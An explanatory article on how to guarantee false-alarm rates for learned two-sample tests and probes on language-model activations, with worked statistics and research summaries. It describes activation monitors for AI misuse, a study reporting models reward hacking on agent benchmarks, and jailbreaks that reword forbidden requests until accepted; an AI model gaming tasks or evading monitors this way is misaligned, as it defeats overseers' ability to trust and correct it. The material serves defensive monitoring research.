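# False-alarm guarantees for learned two-sample tests on AI model activations

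## What is a learned two-sample test on a model's activations?

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same probability distribution. Biologists use one before pooling data from two laboratories, to check that their measurements of the same kind of tissue are comparable. It can also serve as an alarm on an AI model. An operator records the model's internal computations during ordinary, trusted use, records them again later, and tests whether the two recordings differ by more than chance would explain. A real difference means that people are using the model for something new or that the model has started to behave differently.

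A test is *learned* if some part of it was trained on data. Learned tests usually detect more differences, but their false-alarm rate is harder to guarantee. Operators need that guarantee because every alarm takes up someone's time or interrupts someone's work.

### Activations, samples and errors

A large language model processes text as tokens, pieces roughly the length of a short word, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are the model's activations, which some papers call hidden states. They carry a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a person who looks at them sees only lists of raw numbers.

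A long prompt produces thousands of these vectors, so a monitor has to condense them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors for Google's Gemini models that take the vectors from one layer near the middle of the network. The simplest design scores each token and averages the scores. For the statistics, it is easiest to treat each prompt as a single vector, which counts as one observation.

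The *reference sample* is a set of activations from use that the operator trusts to be benign. The *monitored sample* is the set of new activations being checked. The *null hypothesis* is that both come from the same distribution. The operator computes a *test statistic* from the two samples, a single number that tends to be large when the distributions differ. If it exceeds a threshold, the alarm goes off.

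The test can raise an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, or fail to raise one when the distributions differ. The probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true is the *false-alarm rate*, also called the type I error rate or false positive rate. The probability of an alarm when the distributions differ is the test's *power*. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) follows the standard procedure of choosing a *level* α in advance, say 1%, as an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, then finding a threshold that keeps the rate within that bound. Many tests instead report a *p-value*, which is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. Raising an alarm whenever the p-value is at most 0.01 is equivalent to using the threshold for α = 1%.

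A false-alarm rate applies only when nothing has changed, and a good method can bound it for any benign distribution. Power depends on what the change is, and Gretton and colleagues show by example that no test can guarantee it at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions. That's why nearly all the guarantees in this field are about false alarms, while claims about power are based on experiments.

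### The maximum mean discrepancy, worked by hand

The best-known statistic for the job is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a *kernel*, a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two observations are. Write x and x′ for independent draws from the reference distribution P, y and y′ for independent draws from the monitored distribution Q, and E for an average over such draws. Then

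MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)].

This quantity is the average similarity within the reference distribution plus the average similarity within the monitored one, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The estimate from data averages over the observed pairs, excluding each observation's pairing with itself.

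Suppose each activation is a single number. The reference sample is 0 and 1, and the monitored sample is 2 and 3. The kernel is the Gaussian k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), which equals 1 for identical numbers, 0.607 at a distance of 1, 0.135 at a distance of 2 and 0.011 at a distance of 3. Each sample contains one pair, at distance 1, so both within-sample averages are 0.607. The four pairs across the samples have kernel values of 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77.

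Now suppose the same four numbers are split differently, with 0 and 2 in the reference sample and 1 and 3 in the monitored one. The within-sample similarities drop to 0.135, the average similarity between the samples rises to 0.458, and the estimate is about −0.6. A squared distance can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate of one can, because its errors fall on both sides of the true value. Neither this estimate nor the earlier 0.77 is enough to decide whether the distributions differ. With two observations in each sample, chance alone could easily produce 0.77, so the test needs a threshold to determine when an estimate is too large.

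Every kernel of this type has a *feature map* φ, a function that turns an observation into a vector of features, such that k(a, b) is the inner product of φ(a) and φ(b). Squared MMD is then the squared distance between the average feature vectors of the two distributions. The choice of φ determines which differences MMD can detect. With the linear kernel, where φ leaves the observation unchanged, MMD depends only on the means. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, it depends only on the means and variances. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, and its MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a normal distribution with a Laplace distribution that has the same mean and variance but a sharper peak and heavier tails. The Gaussian kernel reveals the differences at the peak and in the tails.

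The *witness function* scores every possible observation by its average similarity to the monitored sample minus its average similarity to the reference sample. The score is high where monitored activations cluster and low where reference activations do. In the toy example, with 0 and 1 as the reference sample and 2 and 3 as the monitored sample, the scores are −0.73 at 0, −0.43 at 1, 0.43 at 2 and 0.73 at 3.

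*A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) describes the MMD statistic as a difference between average witness values. In the toy example, these averages are 0.58 and −0.58, so the gap is 1.16, compared with the 0.77 computed earlier. The gap is larger because each observation helped to build the function that then scored it, and each is perfectly similar to itself. The unbiased estimate drops these self-pairing terms. This correction isn't available when a neural network has learned the witness function, because there are no such terms to drop.

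### Probes and classifiers are learned witness functions

With the linear kernel, an activation's witness score is its inner product with one fixed vector, the monitored mean minus the reference mean. A detector that scores activations by an inner product with a fixed vector, perhaps adding a constant, is a *linear probe*. The simplest witness function is therefore a linear probe whose direction is the difference in means. Logistic regression usually finds a different direction because it also accounts for how the activations spread around their means, but it too produces a scalar score that tends to be higher on one sample than on the other.

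The same goes for any classifier that separates the two samples. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of reference and monitored activations learns the task perfectly, its output in log-odds is log(q(t)/p(t)), where q and p are the densities of the monitored and reference distributions. Unless the distributions are identical, the average of this score is positive over monitored activations and negative over reference activations. The difference between these averages is the Jeffreys divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A real classifier only approximates this score, but the difference between its averages on the two samples is still a usable test statistic. Some recent tests learn more elaborate functions. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) trains networks to remove noise from data and compares their errors on the two samples. With one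 choice of weights, this comparison gives the Jeffreys divergence between noisy versions of the distributions.

The Gemini probes are trained on prompts labeled as cyberattacks or as harmless, so they are witness functions for the difference between those two collections. A two-sample test on live traffic needs no examples of attacks, because its labels only identify the sample each activation came from. It may therefore catch an attack nobody has seen before, but it may also raise an alarm when a new customer brings harmless but unusual work.

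### A batch, a single input, a stream

Operators ask at least three things of an activation monitor, and a guarantee for one of them doesn't carry over to the others.

People monitoring a model may want to judge whether a batch of prompts, such as the last thousand, looks like benign traffic when taken together. This is the two-sample problem in the strict sense, with one decision and one false-alarm rate for the whole batch. It suits attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) addresses attempts to copy a model by sending it large numbers of queries. Each query is plausible by itself, so the detector tests whether a whole window of traffic differs from the benign reference. It compares embeddings of the query text, not activations inside the monitored model.

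Attacks are harder to detect in a batch when they are mixed with ordinary traffic. If a fraction ε of the batch consists of attacks, the average feature vector moves by only ε times the distance between pure attacks and pure benign use. Squared MMD therefore shrinks with ε², as *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) notes, while the gap in witness score between attacks and benign inputs shrinks only with ε. At one attack per hundred prompts, squared MMD is a ten-thousandth of its value for a batch of pure attacks. Random error in the estimate falls roughly as one over the sample size, so detecting the attacks would take about ten thousand prompts, times a constant that depends on the kernel. The main argument for learning the kernel is that a learned kernel can ignore differences among benign prompts, which makes that constant smaller.

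Judging a single input is a different problem, in which the operator must immediately decide whether to let that prompt through. The false-alarm rate is then the share of benign inputs that the monitor flags. Even a rate of 0.1% produces a thousand false alarms a day for a service that receives a million benign prompts a day. The monitor also can't combine weak signals across prompts, since each decision uses only one prompt.

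In the streaming setting, the monitor runs continuously and may raise an alarm at any moment. If an operator applies a batch test with a 1% false-alarm probability every hour to fresh, independent data, the probability of at least one false alarm in a hundred hours is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%, even though each test meets its 1% guarantee. The useful quantities for a stream are therefore the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, or the *average run length*, which is the expected number of observations before the first false alarm. For this operator, the average run length is a hundred batches, or about four days.

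### Monitors in 2026

Most deployed probes classify single inputs and are not two-sample tests. The Gemini probes, for example, give each prompt a score, and a score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure. In a cascade, uncertain cases go to a second language model that examines the text. Probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation, since the monitored model has already computed its activations.

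OpenAI also uses activation probes as the lowest layer of its internal monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists them as "layer 0", followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally a human response.

A month earlier, the interpretability company Goodfire had published probes for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut, such as copying a stored answer, without doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50 to 96% of runs across three open models and three common benchmarks for AI agents. The researchers used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in activation space that accompanies the behaviour. They computed it as a difference in means, which is another name for the linear witness function. According to Goodfire,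 the probes also catch cases that a second language model misses when checking the written reasoning.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a proposal at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes adding a batch-level check to monitors that inspect prompts one at a time. An attacker can get past such monitors by rewording a forbidden request until a version is accepted. The abstract cites recent work in which these iterative jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training) evaded even the strongest of these defences. The proposed method collects incoming prompts and applies an adaptive, calibrated two-sample test to the model's hidden states. The test needs only an attack-free reference. It returns an anomaly score and the features that separate the samples, so an analyst can see where in activation space the batch stands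 out.

The abstract reports significantly better detection than standard two-sample tests on a dataset called llama3-jailbreaks. The features also separated the jailbreaks into two nearly perpendicular groups, one of prompts with elaborate scaffolding around the request and one of direct requests. The same division appeared in benign data, which counts against the idea that a single direction governs whether a model refuses. The abstract doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which is the number readers would most want for a test that adapts to its data.

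The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

### What can be learned

Almost any part of a detector can be learned from data, most obviously the kernel. Even a plain Gaussian kernel has a bandwidth, the distance over which similarity fades. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which detects a language model's hallucinations from its hidden states, sets the bandwidth to the 25th percentile of the pairwise distances in a calibration set. At the other extreme, the feature map can be a whole neural network. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, train a probe with about 350,000 parameters that combines learned features from selected layers and carries a memory from one token to the next.

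The layer and the pooling rule are also choices. Kramár and colleagues try pooling rules that include the average over all tokens, the single highest-scoring token, and the highest average over any ten tokens in a row. They train probes from many random starting points, looking for ones that do well on validation data, and use an automated search to propose new architectures. The last choice is the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data, with most weight on false alarms. Alfano and colleagues set theirs so that the probe flags at most 5% of a set of benign validation traces, where each trace is the record of one session with the model.

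A researcher who tries twenty layers and keeps the one that best separates the two samples has fitted the detector to those samples, even if no optimiser was used. The textbook false-alarm rate assumes that the detector was fixed before the test activations were collected. Naive reuse, which means training a detector on activations and then testing it on the same ones without any correction, violates this assumption, so the textbook rate is no longer guaranteed.

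## Why does a detector raise false alarms when it judges the activations it was trained on?

Training chooses among many possible detectors and favours those that separate the two samples well. Even when nothing has changed, some will do so by luck, and training tends to select one of them. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Two-Sample Testing*, warn that picking a kernel on the test data leads to rejecting the null hypothesis "far too often". With high-dimensional activations, the false-alarm rate can rise from a nominal 5% to almost 100%.

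### Accounting for the choice of test

Suppose an operator has a list of candidate tests. Test i has a statistic τᵢ and a threshold tᵢ, and Aᵢ is the event that the data lead the operator to choose test i. Exactly one of these events happens. Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, use the law of total probability to break the overall false-alarm rate into parts:

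P(alarm | H₀) = Σᵢ P(τᵢ > tᵢ | Aᵢ, H₀) · P(Aᵢ | H₀),

where H₀ is the null hypothesis. The right-hand side is an average over the tests, weighted by how often the operator chooses each one. If every conditional probability P(τᵢ > tᵢ | Aᵢ, H₀) is at most α, so is the average. A textbook threshold controls a different quantity, P(τᵢ > tᵢ | H₀), which leaves out Aᵢ. The two are equal if the choice is independent of τᵢ, for example when the operator picks the layer that is cheapest to record. They come apart when the operator chooses test i because τᵢ is large.

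Suppose two tests have independent scores, each with a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis. A threshold of 1.645 then gives each test a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the operator uses whichever test scored higher, there is no alarm only when both scores are below 1.645. This has probability 0.95² = 0.9025, so the false-alarm rate rises to 9.75%. In the formula, the operator picks each test half the time, and the conditional probability of a false alarm is 9.75% whichever test is picked. The operator would have to raise the threshold to about 1.95 to get back to 5%.

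Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, call the conditional probability the *selective type I error*. Their principle for controlling it is "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." They imagine scientists who measure many quantities, each with a standard normal error, and test only those with a measurement beyond ±1. If the true value is zero, a measurement lies beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time. But among the true zeros that the scientists test, about 16% of measurements lie beyond ±1.96, and getting back to 5% requires a cutoff of ±2.41. *A Selective Approach to Internal Inference* (2015) illustrates the same problem with someone who tosses a coin, sees mostly heads and only then decides to test for a bias toward heads.

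In both of these examples, the test often isn't run, which keeps the unconditional error rate low. But an operator monitoring activations always runs one of the candidate tests, so the conditional errors add up to an inflated overall error rate.

### The best direction among d dimensions

The size of the inflation is easiest to calculate for a linear probe. Suppose an operator records n reference and n monitored activations, each a vector of d numbers that vary independently. For each coordinate j, let zⱼ be the difference between the two sample means divided by its standard error. Under the null hypothesis, and for large n, z₁, …, z_d are independent standard normal numbers. A linear probe combines them with weights β, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and its score is

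T(β) = β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d.

If the operator fixed β before seeing the data, T(β) has a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.645 with a probability of 5%. If the operator instead chooses the β that gives the highest score, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best choice is β = z/‖z‖. The score is then the length of the vector z:

max T(β) = ‖z‖ = √(z₁² + … + z_d²).

This length follows a chi distribution with d degrees of freedom. When d is even, the probability that it exceeds a threshold t has a simple formula. With λ = t²/2,

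P(‖z‖ > t) = e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(d/2−1)/(d/2−1)!).

For t = 1.645, λ is 1.353 and e^(−λ) is about 0.258. With d = 2, the bracket equals 1, so the false-alarm rate is 26%. With d = 6, the bracket equals 1 + 1.353 + 0.915 = 3.268, and the rate is 84%.

| Dimensions d | False-alarm rate with the usual threshold of 1.645 | Threshold that would give 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 26% | 2.45 |
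| 6 | 84% | 3.55 |
| 10 | 99% | 4.28 |

Even with a single dimension, the false-alarm rate doubles because the operator can choose the sign of β after seeing which mean is higher. Under the null hypothesis, the average of ‖z‖² is d, so with 4,096 independent coordinates a typical score is about √4,096 = 64.

Collecting more activations doesn't help, because a larger sample shrinks the chance differences and their standard errors by the same factor. The distribution of ‖z‖ therefore depends on d but not on n. Simpler training doesn't help either, since the best β here is just the standardised difference in means.

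This case is easy to fix because the highest score has a known distribution, so the operator can take the threshold from the last column of the table. Kübler and colleagues show that the same chi distribution applies to correlated statistics if the score accounts for their covariance, which gives the classic Wald test. In their experiments, an uncorrected baseline did not keep its false-alarm rate to the intended 5%. No such formula is available for the score that a neural network reaches after training.

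### Perfect separation of identical distributions

With enough dimensions, a probe can separate two samples from the same distribution without a single mistake. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a widely used open language model, has activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. Suppose an operator collects 1,000 reference and 1,000 monitored activations from the same distribution, and the 2,000 vectors are linearly independent, as vectors in *general position* would be. Write yᵢ = +1 for a monitored activation xᵢ and yᵢ = −1 for a reference activation. A probe with weights w classifies all of them correctly if

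w · xᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 2,000.

These are 2,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, and linear independence guarantees a solution whatever the labels are. A probe trained to separate prompts that arrived in even-numbered seconds from those that arrived in odd-numbered seconds would also get every training example right.

A probe fixed in advance would classify about half of the 2,000 activations correctly, with a standard error of at most 1.1 percentage points. An accuracy of about 52% would therefore trigger an alarm at the 5% level. The trained probe always reaches 100% on its own training data, so the test always raises a false alarm, even though the probe's expected accuracy on new activations from the same distribution is 50%.

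The general result goes back to Thomas Cover, who proved it in 1965. As Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, restate it, there are 2^N ways to divide N points into two labelled classes. If the points are in general position in M dimensions, the number of these labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

C(N, M) = 2 · Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k = 0, …, M − 1.

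When N is no larger than M, this equals 2^N, so every labelling is separable. In the plane, a line through the origin can separate 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. The share is exactly one half whenever N = 2M, which is 8,192 points in 4,096 dimensions. It falls sharply around that number, from about 98% of labellings at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400. With more data than that, perfect separation by luck becomes very unlikely, but the inflated scores in the table above remain.

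Real activations may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026), by the same two authors, points out that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. The number of labellings a probe can separate then depends on how many dimensions the data span, which can be far fewer than the length of the vectors. If the 2,000 activations all lay in a 500-dimensional subspace, the halfway point would be at 1,000, and a probe would have almost no chance of separating a random labelling. Data on a curved surface can be harder to bound in this way, because a surface with few intrinsic dimensions may bend through many directions, and the count depends on the number spanned. For a network that computes its own features before a final linear step, the count depends on how many dimensions those features span, so adding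 features can make perfect separation possible again even if the raw activations span few dimensions.

### The best of 32 layers

When the operator only chooses a layer, the inflation is easy to work out. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. Suppose the operator prepares one valid test for each layer, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and then reports the layer with the strongest result. The arithmetic is the same as for a batch test repeated every hour. If n independent tests each raise a false alarm with probability p, at least one of them does so with probability

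1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For 32 layers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. If the operator also tries three ways of pooling the tokens on every layer, there are 96 tests and the chance is 99%.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, but tests on the layers of one network aren't. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives from the layer below, so neighbouring layers share much of their information and their tests tend to err together. The false-alarm rate would be 34% if the 32 tests behaved like eight independent ones, and would stay at 5% if they always agreed. An operator usually won't know where a given model falls in this range.

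If each of n tests has a false-alarm probability of p, the probability of at least one false alarm is at most n × p, however the tests are correlated. The Bonferroni correction uses this bound. With 32 layers, running each layer's test at a level of 5%/32, or about 0.16%, keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. For the bound to hold, n must include everything the operator tried, even layers and pooling rules that looked unpromising and were left out of the final report. The correction doesn't work for a probe trained on the test data, because training searches over infinitely many directions and there is no finite n to divide by.

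### Distances from a fitted Gaussian

Some detectors learn only from reference activations and have no monitored sample to overfit. They can still go wrong if the operator sets the threshold on the activations that trained them. A simple anomaly detector of this kind fits a Gaussian distribution to N reference activations in d dimensions and scores any activation x by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

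D²(x) = (x − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − μ̂),

where μ̂ is the sample mean and Σ̂ the sample covariance. The score measures how far x lies from the mean, relative to the spread of the data in each direction. With the true mean and covariance, benign activations would have an average score of d.

Take N = 1,000 and d = 512. For the activations used in the fit, the average score is

(N − 1)d / N ≈ 511.

This is a matter of algebra and holds for any data with an invertible sample covariance. For new benign activations from a Gaussian distribution, the expected score is

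(N² − 1)d / (N(N − d − 2)) ≈ 1,050.

A new activation lies about twice as far out, in squared distance, as the activations used to fit the detector, although both come from the same distribution. The covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries, too many to estimate well from 1,000 activations. In some directions, the estimated variance is too small by chance. Dividing by it makes a new activation look unusual, while the fitted activations look normal because the estimate was computed from them.

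According to *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019), if the data are Gaussian, N/(N − 1)² times a training activation's squared distance follows a Beta distribution with parameters d/2 and (N − d − 1)/2. A Beta variable can't exceed 1, so no training activation can have a squared distance above (N − 1)²/N, which is 998 here. The average new benign activation exceeds that limit.

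Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the fitted scores, about 548, expecting to flag 5% of benign traffic. New benign scores have a mean of about 1,050 and a standard deviation of about 95, so the detector flags practically all of them. The chi-squared distribution, which would be correct if the operator knew the true mean and covariance, gives a threshold of 566, which also flags practically all of them. *New insights into the statistical properties of M-estimators* (2017) describes the corresponding effect in signal processing, where estimating the covariance changes the distribution from chi-squared to a scaled beta-prime. With ten thousand reference activations, new benign activations would score about 540 on average, but the chi-squared threshold would still flag about 22% of them.

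### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists produced a well-known false alarm of this kind when they scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the brain that appeared to respond to the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for how many they tried.

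*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. Its opening example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so it has learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and the reviews' sentiment. They tested many combinations of layer and principal component (a direction in which the activations vary strongly) and found several correlations that were significant at the 5% level. The paper acknowledges that a correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations.

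A linear probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. The researchers measured its accuracy by cross-validation, on sentences the probe had not seen in training, so reusing the training data doesn't explain this result. A more likely explanation is that a random network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and words predict sentiment. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

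To guard against that conclusion, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with randomised versions of itself. The researcher resets the weights at random B times, trains a new probe on each random network, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks whose probe does at least as well as the original) / (B + 1).

Each random network has its own probe, so overfitting affects both sides of the comparison. The resulting p-value is valid for any B, but a smaller B raises its minimum, which is about 0.048 with B = 20 and about 0.01 with B = 100.

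The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, with B = 100 for each. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only on the middle layers. The third experiment used a small language model, Pythia-160M, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the model's learned word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings and, by the final layers, clearly better than the random ones.

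The null hypothesis in this test is that the probe's success comes from randomised computation, whereas a two-sample test's null hypothesis is that the distributions are equal, so the two tests can give opposite answers on the same data. In the random BERT, activations for positive and negative reviews come from different distributions. A two-sample test that detects the difference is therefore correct, and the randomised-network test is also correct to find no evidence that training produced it. Comparing the model with random networks doesn't give a false-alarm rate to an operator who wants to know whether traffic has changed. The paper also mentions shuffled labels as a possible null model, and that comparison does test whether two samples differ.

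### Four routes to a valid test

Operators can restore a valid false-alarm rate by making the choice of detector independent of the test data. In sample splitting, they choose the detector on one set of activations and run the test on another, so the choice carries no information about the score. The conditional probability in the selection formula then equals the unconditional one, and the textbook threshold is correct again.

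Another approach is *symmetry*, which allows overfitting as long as it affects all activations equally. The operator can shuffle the labels, repeat the whole training procedure and see how high the score gets by chance. *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025), which fits a Gaussian to classify texts, adds each new point to the data before computing the mean and covariance. Because the new point is then one of the fitted points, the Beta distribution applies to it too, under the Gaussian assumption.

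*Conditioning on the selection* keeps the same data for training and testing but changes the threshold. The operator works out how the score is distributed given that this detector was selected, then sets the threshold from that distribution. Fithian and colleagues raise the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.41 in this way.

A monitor that runs continuously can score each new activation with a detector trained only on earlier ones, then add that activation to the training data after recording the score.

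## What does splitting the sample guarantee, and what does it cost?

With sample splitting, the operator trains the detector on some of the activations and runs the test on the others. The promised false-alarm rate then holds no matter how much the operator trains the detector. But the test has less power because it uses fewer activations.

### The procedure and why it is valid

Suppose an operator has 2,000 reference activations and 2,000 monitored ones.

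1. Divide each sample at random into a training part and a test part, for example 1,000 activations each.
2. Train the kernel, classifier or other witness function to separate the two training parts.
3. Freeze everything, including the layer, the pooling rule and the bandwidth.
4. Compute the statistic on the two test parts and compare it with a threshold that is valid for a fixed detector. Operators usually get this threshold by shuffling the labels of the test activations.

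The proof works by conditioning on the training part. Let G stand for the training data together with every random choice made during training, such as the network's starting weights. Once G is known, the detector is a fixed function. Under the null hypothesis, the test activations are independent draws from a single distribution, and G carries no information about them. Step 4 is then an ordinary test with a fixed detector, so

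P(alarm | G, H₀) ≤ α for every possible G.

Averaging over G gives

P(alarm | H₀) = E[P(alarm | G, H₀)] ≤ α.

The argument doesn't depend on how good the detector is. It holds even if the network memorised its training data or the optimiser failed completely. The probe that separated 2,000 identically distributed activations without a mistake would be right about half the time on a test part, and the test result would be based on that accuracy. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* proves the result for thresholds set by shuffling, with no assumption about the accuracy of the trained networks. A bad network only reduces the test's power. For instance, if the two networks in that method learn the same wrong approximation, the test can't detect a real difference.

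The first inequality holds for each G separately, not just on average over training runs, so an operator who has trained one detector can rely on the bound for that detector.

The proof requires the two parts to be independent and the threshold to be valid for a fixed detector. Shuffling gives a valid threshold at any sample size. Some tests instead use a normal approximation, which is accurate only when the test part is large. For example, *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) describes a witness function learned on one part and scored on the other, with a statistic that approaches a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis.

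### Testing with a classifier

The simplest version of the procedure trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart and uses its accuracy on the test part as the statistic. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) worked out its properties in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. Under the null hypothesis the labels are unpredictable, so the classifier guesses each one correctly with probability ½. The number of correct guesses among n test activations then follows a Binomial(n, ½) distribution.

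If the distributions differ and the classifier's expected accuracy is ½ + ε, the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is 1.645 for a 5% level. A classifier that is right 55% of the time has about 94% power with 1,000 test activations and 72% with 500. The formula shows the trade-off in choosing a split: an operator who moves 500 activations from testing to training needs the extra data to raise the accuracy from 55% to about 57%, just to break even.

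Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small network with one hidden layer of 20 units. When they drew both samples from the same normal distribution, with sizes from 25 to 10,000, the false-alarm rate stayed within 5% apart from random variation. They also used the network to compare machine-learning papers from different subfields. The test had a power of 1.00 on all five pairs of subfields, with at most 394 test examples, and a false-alarm rate of 0.2% when both samples came from the same subfield.

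### Training a kernel for power

A classifier is trained to predict labels, which isn't quite the same as making a test powerful. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train a kernel for power directly. Their kernel has the form

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · q(x, y).

Here φ is a neural network that extracts features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. The number ε, unrelated to the one in the accuracy formula, lies between 0 and 1 and is learned along with the other kernel parameters. The factor q keeps the kernel value small for inputs that are very far apart, even if the network gives them similar features. Because ε is positive, the kernel always includes a positive multiple of q, so the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical, even if training goes wrong.

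A plain Gaussian kernel measures similarity in the same way everywhere, whereas the deep kernel can be sensitive to different directions in different regions. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two mixtures of nine Gaussian clusters. The cluster centres are the same in both mixtures, but the clusters are round in one and stretched in different directions in the other.

The training objective comes from an approximation to the power. With n observations in each sample and a threshold r for n times the estimated squared MMD, the power is about

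Φ( √n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n · σ) ),

where σ/√n is the standard deviation of the estimate when the distributions differ. As n grows, the first term dominates, so the most powerful kernel is approximately the one with the highest ratio

J = MMD²/σ.

Training maximises the ratio J rather than MMD² alone, because multiplying a kernel by ten multiplies its MMD² by ten but also multiplies the noise by ten, which leaves the test unchanged. Training estimates J from the training part, adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by a value near zero, and adjusts all the parameters by gradient ascent. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the training part grows, the estimated ratio approaches the true one for all kernels in the class at once, provided σ stays above some positive constant. With enough data and successful optimisation, the learned kernel therefore also works well on the test part.

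Classifier tests are special cases of the MMD test. Let f(x) be a classifier's score, positive for one class and negative for the other. With the kernel that equals ¼ when both scores are positive and 0 otherwise, the MMD equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and one half. With the kernel f(x)·f(y), it is the difference between the average scores on the two samples. Accuracy treats a confident answer and a near-guess alike, which adds noise to the statistic. Average scores retain that confidence, but with either statistic, training fixes the witness function. With a deep kernel, training fixes only the features, and the test data determine the witness function. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the threshold accounts for this last step, as it would for any fixed kernel.

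The table gives the power of four tests at the 5% level. The physics task compares collisions that produce Higgs bosons with collisions that don't, using four measurements that carry little information about the difference. The digit task compares handwritten digits with images from a generative network.

| Task | Classifier, accuracy | Classifier, average score | Gaussian kernel, trained bandwidth | Deep kernel |
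|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs bosons, 3,000 per sample | 26% | 40% | 38% | 40% |
| Higgs bosons, 5,000 per sample | 59% | 45% | 66% | 70% |
| Digits, 200 per sample | 19% | 23% | 19% | 56% |
| Digits, 400 per sample | 65% | 71% | 36% | 99.6% |

The deep kernel's advantage is large for images and small for the four physics measurements, where a single well-chosen bandwidth does almost as well. Activations have thousands of coordinates, so they are closer to the images in size, but these experiments didn't include any. Liu and colleagues also varied the kernel and the training objective separately. Averaged over four tasks, power was 55% for classifier accuracy, 66% for average classifier scores, 70% for the same score kernel trained on J, and 76% for the full deep kernel trained on J.

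### Learned tests from October 2026

*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* replaces the classifier with two denoising networks, one trained on each sample. The method scores each test observation by the difference between the two networks' errors in reconstructing it, averaged over several noisy copies. It then sets the threshold by shuffling these scores, so the networks don't have to run again for each shuffle.

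One of its experiments resembles a batch with a few attacks mixed in. The reference sample contains only images of the digit 3, and 10% of the images in the other sample are 8s. With 200 training and 200 test images per sample, the four variants of the method had between 50% and 67% power. The deep kernel of Liu and colleagues had 15%, and classifier accuracy had 8%, close to the 5% that a useless detector would reach. The measured false-alarm rates of the new tests stayed close to 5%. Each rate was measured over 250 tests, so chance alone would move it by about 1.4 percentage points.

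The same experiments show that power can depend heavily on the training run. On a ten-dimensional problem where the samples differ only in how two coordinates are correlated, the deep kernel averaged 31% power with 2,000 training and 2,000 test observations per sample. The standard deviation across five training runs was 36 percentage points, so some runs produced a far better detector than others, though the false-alarm guarantee applies equally to all of them.

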